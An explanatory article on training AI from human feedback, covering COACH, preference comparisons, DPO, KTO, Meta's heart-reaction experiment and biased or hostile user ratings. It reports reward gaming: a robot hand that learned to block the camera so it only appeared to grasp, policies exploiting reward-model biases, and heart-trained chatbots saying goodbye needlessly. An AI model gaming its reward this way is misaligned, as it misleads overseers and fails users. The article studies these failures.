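In another of the dog experiments, Ho and colleagues scripted a single dog to improve over four days and then perform perfectly for seven. Participants praised correct steps less as the days went by, though they never stopped completely. If praise were only a label for correct steps, it shouldn't have declined, because a correct step is just as correct on the eleventh day as on the first. Participants may have been responding to progress, or may just have been getting bored.

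MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran an experiment whose results boredom can't explain. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. At first, each participant's dog either walked straight through the green, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. After two rounds, every dog took the roundabout route, so all participants were judging the same behaviour after the same amount of work.

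People rated the first step of that final round on a scale from −50 to 50. The mean score was +9.8 from those whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been middling and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The step was identical, so the feedback must have depended on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. A program that stores each score as a permanent fact about the step would learn from one trainer that the step is good and from another that it is bad, even though all the trainers want the same thing.

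### COACH

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves like a comment on progress. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is again the total discounted future reward from an action, here assuming the agent follows its current policy afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might take.

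Suppose the bad, middling and good routes in the dog experiment are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The advantage of the middling route then depends on what the dog normally does.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the middling route | Mean feedback from trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| Middling | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | −0.5 | −10.8 |

The feedback and the advantage have the same sign for the bad dog and the good dog, but the middling dog is a problem for the theory. Its behaviour hadn't changed, so the advantage is zero, yet trainers clearly punished it. They may have expected a dog in training to improve, and punished it because it didn't. If so, they were judging the dog against their expectations as well as its past behaviour.

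MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on the idea that feedback estimates the advantage. In an actor-critic program, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, the trainer's feedback serves as that estimate.

The update rule follows from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters θ. If ρ is the total discounted reward the policy can expect, the direction in which to change θ to raise ρ fastest is

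$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where d(s) measures how often the agent is in situation s, with later visits discounted. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel out. Subtracting the same number from every action's Q therefore leaves the sum unchanged, which means the advantage can replace Q. The agent also doesn't need to work through every situation and action, because it can learn from the ones it meets. It takes common actions more often, and dividing by their probability corrects for that. If f is the trainer's feedback and α the step size, the update is

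$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Silence changes nothing.

This can explain why praise fades. If a situation has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0, an agent that picks the right one with probability p gets an average value of p, so the advantage of the right action is 1 − p. That advantage falls from 0.9 when the agent is right 10% of the time to 0.1 when it is right 90% of the time. A trainer whose praise follows the advantage will eventually stop praising an agent that always gets it right, and an agent running COACH will keep choosing the right action anyway. But trainers don't always give less feedback as training goes on. Sophie's trainers gave more and more feedback per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they had realised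 that it was working.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. The program kept a fading record of recent actions and applied each press to all of them. The record lost half its strength in just under half a second for +1 and −1, but took almost four minutes for +4, so one +4 press could reinforce a whole chain of behaviour. The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts.

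They also set up a case in which TAMER unlearned a correct behaviour. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

TAMER treats feedback as a measurement of how good an action is, so weak praise can lower its estimate. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving. If the trainer then gives +1 for staying, that is 4 less than predicted, and a step size of 0.6 lowers the prediction to 2.6, below the prediction for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison favours COACH, however, because the only trainer was one of its designers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback it was built for.

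*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH under reward feedback, policy feedback and advantage feedback, which correspond roughly to the quantity, the label and the comment on progress. They found that COACH can settle on worse behaviour than it should with any of the three, even the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three, which is useful in practice because trainers may not all mean the same thing by "good".

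### When users come to expect more

None of these experiments involved thumbs-up ratings of chatbot replies, but people who rate a chatbot have expectations of it, which can rise as it improves or as they try its competitors. If a thumbs-up is partly a comment on progress, it reflects how much better the reply was than the user expected.

Suppose a user expects a reply of quality 0.5 and gets one of quality 0.7. Their approval is +0.2, and they might press thumbs-up. A year later they expect 0.8 and get a reply of quality 0.75. Their approval is now −0.05, although the reply is better than the one they liked. A developer who judged progress by approval would conclude that the chatbot had got worse. A reward model trained on both ratings would learn to prefer the worse reply.

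Higher user expectations would distort an update like COACH's less. Its derivation allows any number to be subtracted from the feedback, as long as that number doesn't depend on the agent's action. A user's expectation meets that condition if they formed it before seeing the reply. Higher expectations would then make ratings harsher without changing, on average, which replies training makes more likely. But this holds only for on-policy data, meaning ratings of the current model's replies, and older ratings reflect the expectations users had when they gave them.

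How ratings are interpreted also matters in long conversations. A chatbot trained to maximise the total number of thumbs-ups in a conversation could learn to keep the user talking without solving their problem, because solving it would end the conversation and the praise. Treating each rating as a judgement of one reply avoids this, but ratings would still shift with the user's expectations. Having the same user judge two replies at the same moment can reduce that problem, because the user's expectations apply to both replies and cancel out of the difference.

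## Learning from choices between two behaviours

Comparing two replies is also easier than scoring one. A person who scores replies out of 10 needs a scale in mind and has to apply it the same way over time, while choosing between two replies requires no scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than scores. Scores can also hide differences, since a user who gives two replies 3 out of 5 may still prefer one of them.

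The drawback of comparisons is that a person has to read or watch two behaviours to supply one small piece of information. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that a choice also comes without reasons, so a user who picks the shorter of two replies may have picked it for its tone. Scores can be useful too. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023) found that good-or-bad ratings shift during training just as scores do, and that a robot learned a reaching task better from rescaled scores than from good-or-bad ratings. Some algorithms, such as KTO, learn from unpaired ratings. But comparisons are the usual way to train a chatbot's reward model, and some products collect them from users. ChatGPT has shown people two replies side by side. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several images per request and, according to Lambert, trains on the user's choice.

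### Turning choices into a reward

The standard method uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each behaviour a reward r and predicts how often people will choose A over B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

How likely people are to choose each option depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, they choose each option half the time. They choose the better option 73% of the time with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

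To fit a reward model, a developer starts with a network that reads a behaviour and outputs r, and then minimises

$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the recorded choices. Each comparison pushes the chosen behaviour's reward up and the other's down, and the size of the push is the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. If the model predicted A with 88% confidence and the user chose A, the push is 0.12. If the user chose B, the push is 0.88 the other way. The pushes balance when the predictions match the actual frequencies, so if 73 users in 100 choose A, the gap settles at about 1.

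Adding 5 to every reward would not change the predictions. The fitted rewards therefore rank replies without showing whether any of them is good, and both replies in a comparison may be wrong. If everybody chooses A over B, the fit also keeps improving as the gap between their rewards grows, without limit. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps every prediction at 95% and reduces the effect of a single mistaken choice.

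Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy π that does best on a reward r has a known form, where π₀ is the starting policy:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging this gives the reward gap between two replies in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

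DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to people's choices.

### Asking for comparisons while the agent learns

Researchers had already trained simple agents on people's comparisons of behaviour, but Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were the first to make this practical for deep neural networks. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in its environment and trained to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. A program sent pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour to a person, who took three to five seconds to choose one, call them equal or skip the pair. The reward model trained on all the choices so far. The reward for a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps, so nobody had to say which moment they liked.

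The program kept three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the choices. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was meant to select the most useful comparisons, but on some tasks it worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the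 agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and then freezing the reward model. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and so repeated the same volley endlessly. A program made the choices in this test using the game's real score, so human error did not cause the failure. The early clips showed only unskilled play, and the reward model had learned only part of what mattered. Once the agent's play changed, the frozen model was scoring situations unlike those it had learned from. Comparisons collected throughout training would have included the endless volleys and corrected the model.

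New comparisons don't help when the person is fooled too. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model was predicting people's choices correctly, and people would have made the same choices in further comparisons of the same kind. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

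### Retraining a chatbot every week

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Anthropic used repeated comparisons to train a chatbot. Paid crowdworkers talked to it about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. For about five weeks, the team trained new reward models and chatbots roughly weekly and gave the new chatbots to the crowdworkers to compare.

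They did this because the reward model was least reliable at high scores, where accuracy mattered most. On ordinary replies, a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was well calibrated, so when two replies' scores differed by 1, people chose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Its predictions were worse at high scores because its training data contained few replies that good. Training the chatbot makes high-scoring replies common, so the latest version was a good source of the missing examples. But training also makes a chatbot's replies more alike, so Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers several versions at once to keep some variety.

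To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two chatbots with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons of the earliest model's replies. The other's comparisons were split equally among that model's replies, replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

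Better replies were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of people's choices between the earliest replies, but only 67% of their choices between those from the weekly models. As with the robot hand, people missed some mistakes. Crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, and weekly retraining can't correct that preference if they keep expressing it.

### Fresh comparisons or a fixed set

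*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most developers still train offline, on a fixed set of comparisons. Most recent work favours online training, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current model's replies.

The largest gains come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which tested four training schedules at Google DeepMind on a model with nine billion parameters. The first collected every comparison from the starting model. The second retrained from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and the third made small updates to both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64. The fourth added to the third an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which was used to choose which replies to have compared. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this schedule matched the results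 of the first with 200,000.

The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues expect at a million comparisons is an extrapolation. Their results also involved no human judges. A larger model trained on human feedback simulated the choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the same simulator scored the finished chatbots. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a system can learn one fixed set of preferences that fits the formula, whereas real users disagree with each other and change their minds.

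In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) suggest why fresh data works better. As a policy improves, more of its replies are close to the best ones, so comparing them gives more information about the remaining differences. For a simplified policy and users whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, they proved that online DPO converges exponentially in the number of rounds, provided each round has enough comparisons. A learner limited to the starting model's replies improves much more slowly.

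Training with a reward model often beats fitting the policy directly, even though a reward model can't add information that wasn't in the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) presents evidence that this happens because judging a reply can be simpler than writing one. Learning a simple reward model first narrows the search to policies that it would rate highly. This fits Asghari and colleagues' finding that none of the versions they tried without a reward model was competitive.

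Training on fresh replies can also give worse results. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained language models across several languages, online DPO did worse than offline DPO. A ready-made reward model rated the new replies in place of people, and the policy learned to exploit its biases. Like the frozen reward model in Pong, this reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online comparisons are also limited to what the learner produces. If neither of two medical answers mentions the right treatment, choosing between them won't teach the learner about it.

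### Taking over as a comparison

A person who takes the controls from a robot can supply behaviour that the robot would not have produced. They are also making a comparison, because they evidently prefer their own action to what the robot was about to do. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) warns against assuming more than this preference. Someone who grabs a robot's arm to save a glass may move it clumsily, and a robot that copied the exact movement would learn to be clumsy.

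Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built a system around such comparisons. The operator wears a headset that shows where the robot plans to move over the next second and a half, and can take over before a mistake happens. During a takeover, the policy still produces a new plan every half second, but the robot doesn't carry it out. The program pairs each rejected plan with the movement the robot actually made from the same position, and a Bradley–Terry-style loss trains the policy to favour that movement over the plan.

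They compared this with HG-DAgger, an established method for learning from human takeovers, on real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five correction episodes per condition, average success rose from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another. Policies trained on early takeovers made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late ones, because late corrections contain many recoveries, which the robot imitates.

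Other systems use takeovers differently. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) marks the robot's last few actions before a takeover as undesirable, which again requires guessing which action prompted the person to step in. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the robot's policy unchanged and steers the robot's movements with a preference model trained on takeovers.

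Robots can also ask people to compare two behaviours, but each answer gives little information, so the choice of question matters. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that asking the questions whose answers were expected to be most informative made learning ten times as data-efficient as with earlier methods. Bıyık's group also trains robots on the moments when a person could take control but doesn't. Their model assumes that people step in only when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort, so if a person does nothing, the robot is probably doing well enough, provided that the person is actually watching.

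### When people want different things

Bradley–Terry gives each reply a single reward for all users. If 60% of users choose reply A and 40% choose reply B, the formula describes one typical user who slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B by chance. But the same figures could come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

Suppose A answers a programming question in expert shorthand and B explains every step. Experts find B a little slow, while beginners can't follow A.

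| Users | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 7 | 6 |
| Beginners | 40% | 1 | 8 |
| Average | | 4.6 | 6.8 |

If everyone chooses the reply they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 magnifies this small lead, so a chatbot that used to give each reply half the time will give A about 98% of the time. Beginners will hardly ever see B, even though it is much better on average.

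More comparisons wouldn't show how badly A serves beginners, because they would make the same choices if they valued A at 7.9 instead of 1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the person is. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

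Hesitation could reveal some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer one behaviour. If experts only slightly preferred A and followed Bradley–Terry with a gap of 1, only 73% of them would choose A. B would then win about 56% of all comparisons, which is the right result. But this works only if everyone's hesitation follows the same scale, and the effect fades as preferences become stronger. If the experts' gap were 3, with B worth only 4 to them, 95% of them would choose A. A would win again, even though B would still have the higher average value.

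With more than two replies, the outcome also depends on which replies are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if people compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by its average share of wins against the others. Suppose the developer adds C, a rambling version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, but beginners still prefer C to A.

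| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. That happens to suit the beginners, but most users still prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that reward models inherit from Borda count. Such models can leave a large group dissatisfied, and their averaging can erase a small group's important preferences.

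People who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the experts pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win again. Users have more reason to misreport than paid annotators, because they use the chatbot afterwards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of values for each reply instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. The model trained on this mixture attributed much more of the variation to hidden context than models trained on either half alone. They then scored each reply by the low end of its range, which penalises replies that some raters might strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model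 scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The new model did so 13% of the time with the cautious scoring and 32% without it. The cautious scoring caused only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. These figures describe the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

If behaviours are ranked by average value, a few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be dangerous, and counting every choice equally limits their influence. A developer who wants to know how much people care could ask them. Bai and colleagues did, but they used the answers only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Bıyık's group has built an interface and a choice model that use the strength of each preference. But one user's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so combining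 their answers brings back the problem of private scales that comparisons were meant to avoid.

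## Training chatbots on buttons and emoji reactions

Most chat products show users one reply with an optional thumbs-up, thumbs-down or menu of emoji, instead of asking them to compare two replies. Annotators who compare replies see both and have to give an answer for every pair. A user who clicks thumbs-up has seen only one reply, so the click doesn't show whether another would have been better.

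Users usually don't click the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted ratings over nine weeks in Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers. Users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

The clicks are also hard to compare with one another, because a thumbs-up for a joke and a thumbs-down for tax advice may reflect how people feel about jokes and taxes. When users compare two replies to the same prompt, the prompt's effect cancels out. Training on separate ratings requires inferring whether a click was about the latest reply, an earlier one or the subject of the conversation.

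Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how well a reward model can learn from labels on single replies instead of comparisons between two. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good if the annotators had chosen it and bad if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. The test was easier than learning from live users, because the annotators had seen both replies and every example had a label.

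### KTO

Developers can train a reward model on single ratings, or skip the reward model, as DPO does for comparisons. The best-known method for training on single ratings without a reward model is KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

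For a rated reply y to a prompt x, KTO first measures how much training has changed the reply's probability:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

As before, π is the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. KTO then compares r with a reference point z₀, the KL divergence between the two. The loss for one rating is

$$\ell = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\,] & \text{if the user liked the reply}\\ \lambda_U\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\,] & \text{if the user disliked it}\end{cases} \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

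Lowering this loss makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. If training raises r for a liked reply only by shifting the whole policy, z₀ rises too and the loss barely falls, so the policy has to learn what was good about that particular reply. The reference point, z₀, represents the user's expectations, but the program calculates it from the policy without measuring what any user expected.

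Bradley–Terry training gives the most weight to the most surprising ratings, whereas KTO gives the most weight to ratings where r equals z₀, and less as r moves away in either direction. With β = 0.1, a liked reply whose r is 50 below z₀ gets only about a thirty-eighth of the maximum weight. This reduces the effect of accidental ratings, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also learn too little from correct ratings that are hard to learn from.

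The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for an imbalance between likes and dislikes. If there are ten dislikes for every like, the paper recommends giving each like 10 to 15 times the weight of a dislike. In one experiment, KTO still beat DPO with 90% of the good examples removed. Across models of one to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO. These experiments used existing research datasets, mostly of comparisons split into separate good and bad examples, so they don't show how well KTO works on clicks from a live product. A developer who counted every reply without a heart as a dislike might need to give each heart, including accidental ones, about 1,000 times the weight of a dislike.

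### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on live reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can add a heart to a reply by holding a finger on it. Their method is called reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF).

They chose the heart partly because it is clearly positive and partly because it was correlated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They estimated how the odds of retention varied with each kind of first-day feedback, after adjusting for differences such as how many prompts the user had sent. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that about 21.3% do.

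This is weak evidence that earning hearts makes people stay, because people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference for a signal that users gave to about 0.1% of replies. Hearts often came in conversations where users were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing.

Han and colleagues built the reward model by training an eight-billion-parameter language model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because a model trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million replies at the natural rate. The extra hearts inflate the predicted odds by a factor of about 111, but they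 do so equally for every reply, so the ranking of replies should not change.

The reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without in 85% of pairs. Some of that accuracy probably came from the conversation, because a user who has just said thank you is more likely to give a heart whatever the chatbot answers. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, which users rarely reward. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone.

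The reward model did predict heart reactions well for whole models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried each version. But none of these versions had been trained on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how far to trust the reward model once a policy starts optimising for its score.

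### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the program generated four replies and trained the chatbot on the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty. All three versions used a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

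| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The reported drop in helpfulness is 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The same calculation gives about 52% for the moderate version. The share of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts also rose, from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions.

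Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat or companionship. The replies were not longer, but they were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. This change was milder than the fawning that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update.

The chatbot also kept saying goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell. In another, the user said hello and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

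The cause was in the training data, where a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation they enjoyed, when the chatbot is saying goodbye. They were probably thanking it for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last reply, so training rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye.

Farewells can't explain much of the 28% increase directly. Even if every added "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the rate would rise by only about 2%. But the test measured hearts per message, so shorter conversations can raise the rate without pleasing anyone more. A user who gives one heart at the end of a ten-reply conversation has a heart rate of 10%. If the chatbot ends the conversation after eight replies and the user still gives one heart, the rate is 12.5%, which is 25% higher.

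Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the moderate weight, although use of "bye" had already nearly tripled in that version. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a chatbot could say goodbye when the user is leaving but would not be rewarded for saying it every turn.

In later work at Meta, Nie and colleagues tried the heart reaction as a signal for the company's chatbot characters but dropped it. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

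Another option is to train a chatbot on many predicted reactions instead of one. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). Their model predicts 39 user behaviours, including appreciation, complaints and returning days later, and a developer gives each a positive or negative weight. In simulated conversations, rewarding only long user messages drew out more distress and rumination. Rewarding only predicted return visits raised predicted retention less than half as much as the best mixture did. A chatbot trained on a mixture then kept more real users in a live test. But retention is a proxy for improvement in users' mental health, which the team could not measure at that scale.

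### How faint the signal is

At a heart rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version's 9.7% increase therefore amounts to 97 extra hearts. Chance alone makes such counts vary, and the standard error of the difference between two versions is roughly the square root of their combined hearts:

$$\sqrt{1000 + 1097} \approx 46$$

The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the aggressive version it is about 19% to 37%.

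A test of this size would miss a real 9.7% increase about 44% of the time. A company would need about 40 million prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% increase, which is large enough to matter in a product with many users. If users rated every reply and liked half of them, it could detect a 9.7% increase with under 2,000 prompts per version.

The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, but Han and colleagues assigned whole users to each version. One enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. With only 97 extra hearts, a few such users could noticeably change the result.

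### Who doesn't click

When users rate one reply in a thousand, some of the other 999 are at least as good as the rated one. Someone who gets a working spreadsheet formula may paste it in and leave. Someone who gets a wrong answer may not notice, or may give up on the chatbot without saying why. RLUF's reward model treats all of these as replies without a heart, the same as a reply that bored the user. TAMER ignores silence, but a model that learns only from hearts has to treat silence as the negative case. It therefore learns more about what pleases people who give hearts than about what helps everyone else.

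Thumbs-down buttons add information about failures, but *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of conversations with Claude, notes that the people who press them are also self-selected.

User ratings of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, gave a misleading picture of its ordinary conversations. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of users gave feedback at some point, an unusually high share. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 2.3% of replies and a thumbs-down to about 2.2%. Only about half of the ratings were therefore positive, whereas paid crowdworkers judged 83% of a sample of replies to be good. Some of this gap comes from disagreement about the same replies rather than from which replies users chose to rate, since the crowdworkers also approved of just over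 half of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of replies were good. For selection alone to cause this gap, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users.

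They tried to correct such averages by grouping conversations by topic, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting each topic by how often it actually occurs. In simulations, the plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points off. The corrected estimate was 4 to 13 points off when they gave the program rough figures for how often users leave each kind of rating, and 22 to 33 points off when they didn't. Ratings alone can't determine a system's quality, because a good system with mostly angry raters and a mediocre system with typical raters can produce the same counts. A corrected average also doesn't help much with training, which depends on knowing which replies were good.

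### Helpers and trolls

Some users who do click are dishonest. Meta expected this with BlenderBot 3, which it released partly to study how a chatbot could learn from the public. According to Shuster, Xu and colleagues' *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta trained the chatbot in large batches instead of after each conversation, which left time to filter the data. About 30% of participants were hostile, either testing the chatbot's limits or sending it abuse.

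Hostile users still gave a good deal of honest feedback. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users liked in hostile conversations, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Discarding all feedback from hostile users would therefore waste useful ratings.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for better ways to filter out bad labels. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from equal numbers of honest "helpers" and simulated "trolls". A program trained a model on part of the data and checked whether its predictions matched the labels in the rest. It could then remove individual labels that looked wrong, users who had too many of them, or both.

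The table gives the classifier's error rate against two kinds of troll. One kind reversed 80% of their labels. The other sent only unsafe messages, written so that the harm was hard to spot, and labelled them all safe.

| Filtering | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who label hidden abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
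| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

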